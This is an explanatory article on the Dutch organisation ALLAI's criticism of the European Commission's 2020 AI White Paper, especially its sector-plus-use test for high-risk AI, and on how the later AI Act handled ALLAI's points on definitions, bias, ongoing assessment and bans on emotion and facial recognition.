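# ALLAI's critique of the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI

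## The White Paper's test for high-risk AI and ALLAI's part in the consultation

ALLAI, the Alliance on Artificial Intelligence, is a Dutch organisation that promotes the responsible development and use of AI. In 2020 it criticised the European Commission's plans for regulating AI, especially the proposed test for identifying "high-risk" AI that would face strict legal requirements. Under that test, an AI application would generally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. ALLAI argued that harmful systems in supposedly safe sectors would escape the rules. The Commission proposed a law in April 2021, which the EU adopted in 2024 as the AI Act.

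The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its test for high-risk AI on 19 February 2020 in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. A white paper is a policy document that the Commission uses to put ideas up for discussion before it drafts a law. This one covered investment, research and skills, and also set out options for regulation, starting from gaps in existing law. EU product safety law generally covered products and not services, so a health or financial service based on AI could fall outside it. It also focused on dangers present when a product goes on sale, although software updates and machine learning can change a system afterwards. Many AI systems are opaque, so victims and authorities could struggle to prove a breach even of laws that clearly applied. Several member states were also considering their own rules, which might split the single market. The Commission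 concluded that a new law specifically on AI "may be needed".

### What the high-risk label would trigger

The mandatory requirements would in principle apply only to applications classified as high-risk, so almost everything in the plan depended on that classification. The European Commission described these requirements as possible features of a law and left the details for later.

Developers would have to train their systems on data broad enough to cover situations that might be dangerous, and representative enough (of gender and ethnicity, for instance) to guard against unlawful discrimination. They would have to keep records of how they chose the data and how they built and tested the system, and in some cases the data itself, so that an inspector could trace a bad decision to its source. They would have to tell those who deployed the system what it could do, under what conditions and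 how accurately. Members of the public would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine, unless that was obvious. The system would have to be robust and accurate, with reproducible results and resistance to attack.

Human oversight would vary with the use. The Commission suggested that a person might have to approve a refusal of social security benefits before it took effect. A credit card application might be refused without prior approval, as long as a person could review the decision afterwards. A driverless car might need a stop button. Remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, could face further requirements of its own.

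To enforce these requirements, the Commission proposed a prior conformity assessment, which would check that a system met them before it went on the EU market. The assessment could involve testing, inspection or certification, and could cover the algorithms and training data. Many products already undergo conformity assessments, and for these the AI check would be part of the existing procedure. If a system failed, its developer would have to fix it, for instance by retraining it on better data. Companies outside Europe would have to comply too. The Commission conceded that a system that keeps learning might need several assessments over its lifetime, and that the duty to provide information was hard to verify in advance. National authorities would therefore also monitor systems already in use.

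An application not classed as high-risk would still have to obey existing EU law, including the rules on data protection, discrimination and consumer rights. The Commission suggested a voluntary quality label for such applications. A company could choose to meet the high-risk requirements, or a similar set, and use the label to advertise this. Once it opted in, it would have to comply.

### How the sector-plus-use test worked

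An application met the first criterion if it was used in a sector where significant risks could be expected, given what people typically do there. The law itself would list these sectors "specifically and exhaustively", rather than leaving companies or courts to decide case by case, and the EU would review the list from time to time. The European Commission named healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as likely entries, and explained in a footnote that the last of these could include asylum, migration, border control, the courts, social security and employment services. Finance was not among the examples, but the Commission used the credit card refusal in its own discussion of oversight for high-risk applications, so its officials may well have expected a longer list.

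Under the use criterion, the application also had to operate in such a manner that significant risks were likely to arise. Here the Commission offered no list. It suggested looking at the impact on the people or companies affected, and gave three kinds of impact as examples:

- legal effects on the rights of a person or company, or effects of similar weight;
- a risk of injury, death or significant damage, whether material or immaterial;
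- effects that a person or company could not reasonably avoid.

The use criterion existed because much of the software used in a high-risk sector poses little risk. The Commission's example was a hospital's appointment system. Healthcare would be on the list, so the system would meet the sector criterion. But a scheduling flaw would not normally pose a risk serious enough to justify legislation, so the system would fail the use criterion and stay outside the new rules. Software that recommended drug doses in the same hospital would presumably meet both criteria, since an error could injure a patient.

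The two criteria were cumulative and together set a single threshold. An application that met both was subject to the mandatory requirements, while the new law would treat an application that met only one the same as an application that met neither. The Commission did write of assessing "the level of risk of a given use", and Dignum, Muller and Theodorou, in *First analysis of the EU Whitepaper on AI*, took this to mean that the use criterion could accommodate different levels of risk. But the level mattered only for deciding whether a use in a listed sector was risky enough. In a sector that was not on the list, nobody would assess the level of risk, however serious the effects of the use. ALLAI's objection starts from this case.

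The Commission did allow for exceptions, which it would treat as high-risk in every sector. One was the use of AI in recruitment and in other situations affecting workers' rights. The other was remote biometric identification, together with "other intrusive surveillance technologies". By remote biometric identification the Commission meant establishing who many people are, at a distance, in a public space and continuously, by checking their faces or other bodily features against a database. An automated gate at an airport, which compares a traveller's face with a single stored image to confirm an identity, did not count. The whole rule can be written in one line:

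high-risk = (listed sector AND risky use) OR exception

The last term was the least settled. The Commission called these cases "exceptional instances", offered the two as illustrations, and said it might consider further applications that affect consumer rights. It referred to the risks at stake but gave no general rule for deciding which other uses qualified.

The European Commission built the test this way for proportionality and legal certainty. It did not want a law so prescriptive that it put a disproportionate burden on companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, and each criterion excluded a large class of applications. It also wanted a definition that everyone concerned could easily understand and apply. The sector list was easy to apply, since a company in an unlisted sector would only have to rule out the exceptions to know that the new requirements did not apply to it. The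 use criterion was harder to apply because phrases such as "significant risks" and "similarly significant effects" leave much to interpretation. Most of the test's certainty therefore came from the sector list, which ALLAI wanted to remove.

### ALLAI and its founders

The Commission opened a public consultation on the day it published the White Paper. It first set a deadline of 19 May 2020, then extended it to 31 May and finally to 14 June (Agence Europe, *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14*, 2020).

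ALLAI was then less than two years old. Catelijne Muller, Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe had launched it at a conference in Amsterdam in October 2018. Shortly before the launch, Muller argued in *Why Entire society needs to be involved in AI* that business could not deal with the challenges of AI alone, and that governments, trade unions and employers, scientists, consumers and public institutions all had to take part. According to AIhub's *ALLAI* profile, the founders were the three Dutch members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission had set up to advise it. The Commission stated in the White Paper that it had taken the group's ethics guidelines into account in framing the requirements for high-risk AI, so two of ALLAI's founders were about to criticise a plan that drew on their own group's work.

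Muller, ALLAI's president, was also rapporteur on AI in 2020 for the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups. A rapporteur drafts the committee's opinion on a subject and steers it to a vote. That year she also advised the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU. One of its committees was studying whether to draw up a legal framework for AI and formally engaged ALLAI as an adviser, according to ALLAI's *The Impact of AI on Human Rights*. Her report for that committee is dated 24 June 2020, the day before a section of the EESC approved her draft opinion on the White Paper.

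### The four texts

ALLAI's critique appears in four texts of differing status. ALLAI posted the "First analysis" on its website on 22 February 2020, three days after the White Paper came out. Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University in Sweden, signed it with Muller and Andreas Theodorou, a postdoctoral researcher at Umeå who was not one of ALLAI's founders. In this quick, friendly commentary, they welcomed the White Paper as "a good first step", expected the test to attract much attention during the consultation and promised to contribute to a better test.

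*Final analysis of the EU Whitepaper on AI* followed on 16 June, under the same three names. Its web page repeats the opening and conclusion of the February text almost word for word, but gives the expected date of legislation as the beginning of 2021 rather than by the end of 2020. The bibliographic site BibBase lists the work as a 2020 technical report by Muller, Dignum and Theodorou. The text went online two days after the consultation closed, and the page does not present it as ALLAI's formal reply to the Commission. The three may have filed the same text before the deadline and published it afterwards, or they may have written it only for the public.

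The third text is the opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), *White paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which the Commission requested on 9 March. Muller wrote it with a study group of 12 members from all three EESC groups, according to ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller presents EESC opinion on EU Whitepaper on AI*, and presented it to the full assembly on 15 July. The members adopted it by 207 votes to none, with 6 abstentions. The EESC's English copy dates the adoption to 15 July, but the text in the EU's Official Journal and the EESC's press release both give 16 July.

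That vote made the opinion the EESC's position rather than ALLAI's. Even so, the opinion repeats whole sentences of ALLAI's February analysis with small changes, including the remark that the White Paper had a slightly "fatalistic" tone. Arguments that Muller and two colleagues had published in February thus won the support of representatives of both employers and trade unions, with nobody voting against. The opinion was only advisory, and the Commission was free to disregard it.

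ALLAI wrote the last of the four texts in its own name. On 23 July 2020 the Commission published an Inception Impact Assessment, a short outline of its options for an AI law, from no change to binding criteria for all applications. Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020) gives 10 September as the closing date for comments. ALLAI sent in feedback and, on 16 September, posted a summary of it, *Next phase of the European AI regulation process*. The White Paper consultation had ended weeks before ALLAI sent this feedback, which addressed the Commission's next step towards a law.

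## Where ALLAI said the test fails, and what it proposed instead

Dignum, Muller and Theodorou shared the Commission's aim of keeping strict regulation away from most AI. They also accepted that the same software can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Their example was a system that channels the open Wi-Fi signal in a shopping mall. They agreed that this use was not high-risk, but thought the same system would be high-risk in a hospital or a military setting because of cybersecurity or privacy. (The White Paper did not cover military AI.) This example seems to support the sector criterion, since the risk changes with the sector.

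They then turned the example around and asked what would happen to a harmful use in a sector that the Commission considered safe.

### Three harmful uses in low-risk sectors

Dignum and colleagues considered three services as a thought experiment. They wrote that targeted advertising could segregate and divide people, that search engines made biased search predictions, and that video recommender systems put "likes" above quality and diversity and so amplified fake news and disturbing footage. They expected the Commission to classify advertising, information and entertainment as low-risk sectors. In that case, none of these services would have to meet the new requirements, whatever harm they caused.

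The Commission could still cover these three services by declaring each one an exception. But exceptions were meant to be rare, and adding these would raise the number from two to five. Dignum and colleagues concluded that the sector criterion might not be the most effective way to spare most AI from strict regulation.

The wording of this passage has changed since February 2020. In the copy that AIhub posted that month, Dignum and colleagues wrote that the three services would have to undergo the prior conformity assessment, whereas ALLAI's page now refers more broadly to "regulatory requirements". ALLAI edited its page as late as November 2020 and may have made the change then. The change makes little difference, because the Commission intended the requirements and the assessment for the same applications.

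Sector and use can combine in four ways:

| Sector | Use | Example | Result under the sector-plus-use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Risky | Wi-Fi system in a hospital, as ALLAI saw it | High-risk |
| Listed | Not risky | Appointment scheduling in a hospital | Not high-risk |
| Not listed | Risky | Targeted advertising, as ALLAI saw it; recruitment software at a retailer | Advertising: not high-risk. Recruitment: high-risk, but only as an exception |
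| Not listed | Not risky | Wi-Fi system in a mall | Not high-risk |

Advertising and recruitment have the same combination of sector and use but get opposite results. The European Commission singled out recruitment because of its importance to individuals and the EU's existing law on equality in employment, but these reasons don't establish whether advertising deserved the same treatment.

As the table shows, removing the sector criterion changes the result only where the use is risky and the sector is not on the list, and those are the cases that worried ALLAI. The mall's Wi-Fi and the hospital's appointment system would stay outside the rules because neither is a risky use, and the hospital's Wi-Fi would stay inside. If companies and officials could apply the use criterion reliably, the sector list would not help separate dangerous applications from safe ones. The case for the list therefore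 has to rest on convenience, or on a fear that people would apply the use criterion too broadly.

The Commission could have answered this criticism by adding advertising and the media to its list of sectors, which was not final. Dignum and colleagues did not discuss this option. The use criterion would then have separated a system that targets political messages from one that plans billboard repairs. This might have worked for advertising, but it works less well for techniques used across the economy. A recommender system, for example, can rank films, news, clothes or loans. To cover such techniques, the Commission would have had to list most sectors, and the sector criterion would then have excluded very little.

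Dignum and colleagues cited no research for the harms they named. This matters less because their argument requires only that serious harm be possible in an unlisted sector. The sector-plus-use test would not have required anyone to check whether such harm was happening. Existing EU law would still apply to these services, and Dignum and colleagues did not claim otherwise.

### The "window" in the EESC opinion

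By July, Muller and her study group had sharpened the argument. In its opinion, the EESC warned that the sector criterion could exclude "many" applications and uses that were intrinsically high-risk. The text no longer mentioned search engines or video recommenders. It still included targeted advertising, but added "discriminatory" effects to the segregating and dividing ones. It also said these effects might appear in elections and in personalised pricing, where a seller uses data about customers to charge them different prices.

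Personalised pricing was an obvious candidate for the further consumer-rights exceptions that the European Commission had left open, but the Commission had not provided for anything similar for elections.

The EESC also described the gap as a "window" for circumventing the rules. This is a stronger charge than the one in February because it implies that companies might exploit the gap on purpose. Targeted advertising is a poor example, since an advertising company is already in the advertising sector and need not do anything to stay outside the rules. A better one would be a company that presents its symptom checker as a lifestyle app to keep it out of healthcare, but the EESC gave no such example. Still, the Commission had not explained how to assign an application to a sector when its maker, buyer and purpose pointed to different ones. A company facing costly duties in one sector and none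 in another would have a reason to present its product as belonging to the second.

The EESC recommended that the Commission instead draw up common characteristics of applications or uses that are high-risk in any sector. A new use with these characteristics would fall under the law at once. Under a list of exceptions, lawmakers have to name each use, so a new one isn't covered until they amend the law to include it.

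Neither ALLAI nor the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) wrote the characteristics down. Muller came closest in *Artificial Intelligence*, the EESC's press release on the vote, where she stressed that many applications strongly affect fundamental rights, meaning not only privacy but also rights such as those to demonstrate and to join a union. A strong effect on fundamental rights could therefore have been one characteristic, though a very broad one.

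For the workplace, the EESC asked more specifically that the Commission treat AI used in firing, and in assessing and evaluating workers, the same way as AI used in recruitment. The White Paper already covered part of this, because its exception for recruitment extended to "situations impacting workers' rights". Dismissal would surely qualify, but a productivity score might not, at least until a manager acted on it, so the request would have removed a doubt. It would also have lengthened the list of exceptions, which the EESC wanted to replace. In the same paragraph as this request, the EESC asked the Commission to look for common characteristics of high-risk uses at work, which suggests that it saw the longer list as a fallback.

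### Why dropping the sector criterion would not be enough

Facebook's news aggregation is a harder example to deal with than targeted advertising. The European Economic and Social Committee's press release says that advertising is a low-risk sector and that the news aggregation "can be regarded as a low-risk use". But Muller argued that fake news and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) had spread across Facebook during election campaigns and could influence how people voted, with interference even from outside Europe.

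If news aggregation is a low-risk use, as the press release suggests, it fails both criteria, so removing the sector criterion would still leave it outside the rules. The opinion avoids this problem because in it the EESC treated the effects of targeted advertising as "a high-risk use or effect". Although both texts come from the same EESC vote, the opinion implies that the obstacle was the sector criterion, while the press release implies that the use criterion was an obstacle too.

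The press release has the better diagnosis because the European Commission's examples of risky use, apart from a broad reference to damage, focus on identifiable victims who suffer a legal effect, an injury or something they cannot avoid. A voter might see somewhat more misleading posts than usual in the weeks before an election. The voter's legal rights are unchanged, nobody is injured, and the voter could close the app. Any serious harm comes from millions of people seeing such posts at once, and it falls on the election rather than on any one of them.

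ALLAI's second proposal, a single sentence in the February analysis, addresses this. Dignum and colleagues suggested adding society and the environment to the impacts covered by the use criterion. The EESC repeated the suggestion almost as briefly. Neither text connects it to the argument about low-risk sectors, which depends on it. Facebook's news aggregation could meet the use criterion only if harm to society counted, and meeting that criterion would make it high-risk only if the sector criterion were dropped.

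A company deciding whether to pay for a prior conformity assessment would probably read the Commission's original criterion narrowly. A generous regulator might have reached the result the amendment sought without any change to the wording, by treating the Commission's examples as only examples and relying on its mention of fundamental rights among the interests to protect. The EESC itself counted fair and open elections among those rights.

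The White Paper's own introduction also supported the proposal. There the European Commission wrote that AI's impact should be considered from the perspective of society as a whole as well as the individual, and that environmental effects needed attention across a system's lifecycle, including the resources used to train it. The Commission applied neither point in its examples of risky use. The EDPS (2020), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, also noticed the omission of society. It recommended a framework that would protect communities and society as a whole, along with a "more robust and nuanced" classification of risk.

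ALLAI did not develop the environmental half of its proposal. It gave no example of an application in an unlisted sector that damaged the environment, and it is hard to judge how many systems this addition would have brought in.

### The cost in legal certainty

Dropping the sector list would have removed some of the predictability the Commission wanted from it. With common characteristics, a company in any sector would have to compare its system with a general description before selling it, to find out whether it needed a prior conformity assessment. A large company can ask its lawyers, but a small one might pay for an assessment it did not need, or skip one it did need and learn of the mistake from an authority after the product was on the market.

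This drawback would mainly affect companies in unlisted sectors. Companies in listed sectors already had to work out what the Commission meant by "significant risks", so it would affect them much less.

Some characteristics are easier to assess in advance than others. A developer can tell before launch whether a system makes decisions about individual people, and can estimate how many people it will reach. Reach is a plausible measure of social impact. Keidanren (2020), the Japanese business federation, told the Commission that AI's effect on society, the environment and fundamental rights depends largely on how many people use a product and how they use it, rather than on the size of the company behind it. Other characteristics concern a system's results, which are harder to assess. For example, nobody can establish before launch that an advertising system will divide society, and experts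 may still disagree about it years later.

Most of the harms in ALLAI's three examples are of this uncertain kind. To make them usable in law, the Commission would have had to translate them into features that a developer can observe, such as ranking political content for a large audience. Each translation would make the law more predictable, but it would also bring the common characteristics closer to a list of specific uses, with the gaps that ALLAI wanted to avoid. ALLAI and the EESC left this work to the Commission, so they never tested their proposal by drafting it.

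Businesses wanted certainty, but not all of them thought it required a list of sectors. When the Commission invited comments on its Inception Impact Assessment, CCIA (2020), a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked for a clear and narrow definition of high risk based on specific use cases. The European Banking Federation, in its *EBF response to the European Commission Inception Impact Assessment* (2020), opposed any new law on AI. If there had to be one, it wanted "clear and objective criteria" that applied to the same high-risk use regardless of the type of provider. Bitkom (2020), the German digital industry association, stayed closest to the White Paper. It would have accepted a high-risk scheme in the sectors the Commission had named, but only where a review of existing rules found gaps.

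CCIA preferred a list of specific uses, which would be about as easy to consult as a list of sectors and could cover uses in any part of the economy. The AI Act later went in this direction. Such a list would not have satisfied ALLAI completely, because lawmakers would still have to foresee each use. Its contents would also have been disputed. The European Banking Federation wanted to include only applications that could cause serious harm to citizens, for example by putting their lives at risk, which would very likely have excluded search engines and video recommenders.

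### Levels of impact and the Commission's options

The Commission had asked how broadly a law should define AI, and had mentioned techniques such as machine learning and expert systems. In its comments on the Inception Impact Assessment, ALLAI recommended setting the law's scope by the technology's level of impact on people and society, rather than merely by its technical specifications, and argued that this would leave fewer loopholes. It also asked the Commission to add "societal issues" to its description of the problem and "fair societal outcomes" to its objectives.

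This approach merges the question of whether something is AI with the question of whether it is high-risk, which the White Paper kept separate. Merging them has some merit. The European Banking Federation, which otherwise wanted a much narrower law, complained that it would be unfair to treat a well-validated machine learning system as high-risk but not a bad system of hand-written rules. Classifying systems by impact would remove that unfairness, while the narrow definition of AI that the Federation requested might make it worse.

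The Commission had set out four options besides leaving the law as it was. Option 1 was "soft law", or non-legislative measures to encourage industry to act by itself. Option 2 was a law creating a voluntary label. Option 3 was a law with mandatory requirements for one category of AI (3a), high-risk AI (3b) or all AI (3c). Option 4 was any combination of these, depending on the level of risk. ALLAI chose a combination of 2, 3a and 3b, but defined each in its own way. Keidanren's reply quotes the Commission's wording of 3a and 3b, and the description of option 2 comes from the European Banking Federation.

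| Option | As the Commission described it | As ALLAI wanted to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A law setting up a voluntary labelling scheme | Soft law for low-impact AI, including voluntary labels |
| 3a | A law limited to one category, notably remote biometric identification | Restrictions, conditions, safeguards or boundaries for a few exceptionally impactful applications or uses |
| 3b | A law limited to high-risk AI, identified by sector and use "or could be otherwise defined" | Mandatory requirements for medium- to high-impact AI, with "common denominators" to determine the level |

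ALLAI's description of option 2 does not quite match the Commission's. Soft law was the Commission's option 1, while option 2 required legislation, even though companies would be free to ignore the label. ALLAI also wrote of "mandatory labelling" for the applications under 3a and 3b, where the Commission wrote of mandatory requirements. These may be slips in a short summary, but they leave some doubt about how much law ALLAI wanted for low-impact systems.

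The European Banking Federation pointed out that a voluntary label marking some low-risk applications as trustworthy may lead customers to conclude that the others are not. Companies would then feel obliged to apply for the label, and market pressure would impose new duties on applications that were supposed to be free of them.

Under 3a, ALLAI wanted a broader category than the Commission's, which was mainly about biometrics. Under 3b, the Commission's phrase "or could be otherwise defined" left room to replace the sector-plus-use test. ALLAI proposed replacing it with common denominators, evidently a new name for common characteristics. Bitkom and the European Banking Federation were also prepared to accept 3b, at least as a second choice, but they meant the White Paper's version.

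ALLAI's scheme had no sector list, and it replaced the Commission's proposed single threshold with three tiers. It placed "medium" impact in the tier with mandatory requirements, so the law would probably cover more systems than the Commission had planned, although ALLAI gave no example of a medium-impact system. Companies would also have to consider two boundaries, one between low and medium impact and another between high and exceptional.

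In its summary, ALLAI did not name the common denominators that would have to set both boundaries between tiers. The mall's Wi-Fi system would presumably belong in the lowest tier. A video recommender is much harder to place, and two people who accepted the whole scheme could still disagree about its tier.

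## ALLAI's other objections and what became of them

Besides the sector-plus-use test, ALLAI objected to the Commission's definition of AI, its account of bias, its reliance on a check before sale, and its apparent assumption that society could regulate AI but not refuse it. The later law moved towards ALLAI's position on all four points, but seldom adopted it fully. This doesn't show that ALLAI changed lawmakers' minds.

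### What counts as AI

The European Commission wrote in the White Paper that AI, "simply put", is "a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power", and later called data and algorithms the main elements of AI. Dignum and colleagues replied that this describes any software ever written. A payroll program, for example, fits the definition. They thought a definition should refer to how a system behaves, and warned that a company could otherwise avoid the rules by claiming that its product was "dumb" software.

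ALLAI also objected that the definition was too narrow because it made data essential, which left out systems that reason from rules and encoded knowledge. An expert system, for example, might suggest a diagnosis by applying rules that doctors have written down. Read literally, the definition cannot both cover all software and leave out expert systems. The second objection fits the rest of the White Paper better than the definition. In its passage on training data, the Commission wrote that "without data, there is no AI", and a requirement for good training data means little for a system that isn't trained on data.

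But the Commission had also quoted a longer definition in a footnote. This definition, from the High-Level Expert Group, says that AI systems "can either use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model", so it covers the systems Dignum and Muller thought the Commission had excluded. Both belonged to that group, yet their analysis does not mention the footnote.

ALLAI itself describes AI as software that operates autonomously, produces statistical results, adapts as it learns about its context, and interacts with people and its surroundings. By "statistical" it means that the software does not link cause and effect, yet elsewhere in the same text it praises symbolic AI for being able to do so. If a system needs all four features to count as AI, the description excludes the rule-based systems ALLAI wanted the law to cover. The EESC repeated both complaints in July but left out the four features.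 It observed instead that a legal definition has to meet demands, such as precision and permanence, that a scientific one does not.

The Commission took a different approach in its 2021 proposal. Article 3(1) defined an AI system as software that uses a technique listed in Annex I and generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set (reproduced in a Council working paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)*, 2021). Annex I listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (naming expert systems), and statistical, search and optimisation methods. This list settled the complaint about rule-based systems but did less to address the complaint about breadth, because much ordinary software uses statistics or optimisation.

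Parliament and the Council dropped the list of techniques. The definition in force, which appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, turns on whether a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. It can be set beside ALLAI's four features:

| ALLAI's feature | Closest element of the Act's definition |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | The system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" |
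| Statistical | None; the system must infer, by whatever method |
| Adaptable | The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so this is optional |
| Interactive | Its outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments" |

The final text thus describes behaviour, as ALLAI wanted, and avoids the feature that caused ALLAI trouble. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explains that inference includes reasoning from encoded knowledge, but that the definition should not cover systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. Under this definition, an expert system that draws its own conclusions is AI, while a program that rejects every application above a fixed income is not, even if the rule is unjust. Lawmakers also wrote in the recital that they wanted to align the definition closely with the work of international organisations,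 which gives the wording a source other than ALLAI.

ALLAI was interested in rule-based systems partly because it had a low opinion of deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks. Dignum and colleagues wrote that a deep learning system could label a picture of a cat but would have great difficulty describing a cat's properties. Chatbots built on deep learning can now easily describe cats and compare them with dogs or chickens.

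### Bias in goals as well as data

The White Paper's main safeguard against discrimination was the requirement for representative training data. Dignum and colleagues argued that good data would not be enough, because designers also choose a system's inputs and goals. Designers of a fraud-detection system, for example, can aim to find as many potential fraudsters as possible or to avoid flagging innocent people.

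Suppose a benefits agency uses software to give each of 10,000 claims a suspicion score, and 100 of the claims are fraudulent. If the agency investigates every claim with at least a moderate score, it might catch 90 frauds and also investigate 900 honest claimants. If it investigates only the claims with the highest scores, it might catch 50 frauds and investigate 40 honest claimants. The data and the model are the same in both cases, and better data would not settle which policy to choose.

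So far this is a choice between two kinds of error, not a bias against anyone in particular. It becomes discriminatory if the honest people investigated come disproportionately from one group, and the more aggressive goal then greatly increases the harm to that group. Dignum and colleagues did not draw this distinction. They used "bias" for almost any value judgement in a design, which makes it nearly true by definition that nobody can remove all bias from AI. Their practical advice does not depend on this wider meaning. They wanted developers to study a system's likely legal, ethical and social effects, audit its outputs, and keep monitoring it.

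The EESC overstated the problem when it wrote that the White Paper dealt "only" with bias in relation to data. The White Paper also named "flaws in the overall design of AI systems" as a source of risk to fundamental rights. It suggested that developers document what a model "shall optimise for", which would have put the fraud system's goal on record. ALLAI's criticism was stronger on the remedies, since the one requirement written specifically to prevent discriminatory outcomes concerned data sets.

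The same is largely true of the law. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal described rules on the design and quality of data sets, with further duties on testing and risk management, as the proposal's means of reducing algorithmic discrimination. Article 10 of the adopted Act still focuses on data. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, to examine their data sets for harmful biases and take steps to detect, prevent and correct them. It mentions design choices only as part of managing data. For systems that involve no training, it covers only the data used to test them.

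Other provisions cover the fraud system's goal. Annex IV requires the provider to record what the system is designed to optimise for, and Article 9 requires it to manage the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. No article limits how many innocent people a system may flag for each fraudster it finds.

Lawmakers came a little closer to ALLAI's view in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act. They acknowledged that bias can also result from the actions of deployers, the organisations that use a system. To check whether its software flags one ethnic group more than others, an agency needs data on ethnicity, which data protection law tightly restricts. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to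 other AI systems, but does not oblige those newly covered to look for bias.

### Why one assessment is not enough

Dignum and colleagues supported testing AI before sale, but feared that a prior conformity assessment, even if repeated regularly, would not keep a system trustworthy. They called for a continuous "socio-technical" approach, which treats the software and the people and institutions around it as one system. Within an organisation, everyone from management to the front office would take part. On public policy, academics from many fields would work continuously with businesses, NGOs, and employers' and workers' organisations.

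A technical assessment can miss harm that comes from how people use the software, as in the fraud example. An assessor may correctly find that the software's scores are accurate enough to help choose cases for review. A year later, overworked staff may be treating a high score as proof of fraud and stopping payments without looking further. Claimants are now worse off, but a second test would give the same result because the software has not changed.

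Yet the Commission had proposed more than a single test. It wanted repeated assessments for systems that keep learning, "a continuous market surveillance scheme", and consultation with consumer organisations, researchers and others as the rules developed. ALLAI mainly added attention to the organisation using the system, but did not turn this into a procedure. Unlike a conformity assessment, which has requirements that a product can pass or fail, looking at a technology "from all perspectives" has no obvious pass mark, and a small company would struggle to know when it had done enough.

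In its September feedback, ALLAI named the idea an "ex-durante mechanism". Lawyers call a check before an event *ex ante* and one after it *ex post*. ALLAI's term refers to the period during use, although its mechanism would also have included checks before and after. To support the mechanism, ALLAI recommended a European AI Authority within a global framework of such authorities. It did not specify what the authority could order a company to do, or whether it would be independent of the Commission.

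The Act includes several duties that continue after sale. Article 9 requires providers to manage risk continuously throughout a high-risk system's life. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which Eduverse's copy of the Act defines as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use so that the provider can correct problems. A "substantial modification" generally requires a new assessment. The term means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, so the organisation using the system has duties too, as ALLAI wished.

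This amounts to much of an ex-durante mechanism, but most of the work falls to the provider, who may never see how an agency's staff treat a score. Much of it also does not apply yet. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 9 and 10, to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They also replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template.

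The European authority ALLAI proposed also has a partial counterpart. In 2021 the Commission proposed leaving enforcement to the member states, with a European Artificial Intelligence Board to help them cooperate. The adopted Act also gives a role to an AI Office, but this office is part of the Commission. Since the 2026 amendments, it alone has supervised most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. These powers cover the search engines and video recommenders that worried ALLAI, but the office can only enforce whatever duties the Act places on those services.

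### The option of refusing AI

ALLAI objected to the White Paper's "fatalistic" tone, arguing that people can reject a type of AI, or a particular use of it, rather than only regulate its use. Dignum and colleagues called this the "human-in-command" approach. They suggested that people might reject a technology because it might create "a world that we do not want to live in", but they did not say who would decide this or by what test.

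In February, Dignum and colleagues called the European Commission's approach to facial recognition "a smart strategy". The Commission had proposed no ban, and had promised a European debate on what circumstances, "if any", might justify remote biometric identification in public places. In their view, this gave the Commission time to think while stressing the limits already set by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They quoted Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the Commission, who had told journalists that the answer under the GDPR would be "don't use it" because nobody could obtain consent. The White Paper, however, explained that the GDPR does allow such identification on a few grounds, chiefly substantial public interest.

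The position was much firmer by July, when the EESC, in an opinion that Muller drafted, called for a ban on the widespread use of biometric recognition for surveillance or to track, assess or categorise people, their behaviour or their emotions. It would allow other uses only if they had a scientifically proven effect, and only in a controlled environment under strict conditions. It also wanted to keep emotion detection out of workplaces, arguing that no sound evidence shows that a face, voice or heart rate reveals a person's inner state.

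The EESC had also found a gap in the GDPR, which defines biometric data as data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Software that judges whether a job applicant seems nervous may not need to identify anyone, so it might not be covered by the restrictions that the February analysis had relied on.

The EESC's scientific argument works well against emotion detection but not against facial recognition, which becomes a more powerful surveillance tool as its accuracy improves. Against facial recognition, the EESC argued instead that people who feel watched change their behaviour, which interferes with their private life and may deter them from assembling. It did not define "widespread", so the boundary of its main prohibition remained unclear.

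In its 2021 proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, the European Commission accepted that the law should forbid some AI practices outright, and it proposed to restrict police use of live facial recognition in public. It did not propose a general ban on emotion recognition, but its transparency rules would require telling people when such a system was analysing them.

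Parliament and the Council went further. As Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains, Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This is close to what the EESC asked for, and goes beyond its request about workplaces by including schools. But the exceptions fit badly with the EESC's reasoning, because a system that cannot read emotions cannot read them for safety purposes either. The ban also doesn't cover shops that analyse their customers' faces. Lawmakers dealt with the gap in the GDPR's wording by leaving unique identification out of the Act's definition of biometric data.

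The AI Act restricts surveillance much less than the EESC wanted. Article 5 bans the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions. But police may still use live facial recognition in public for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and Article 5 does not ban facial recognition searches of recorded footage.

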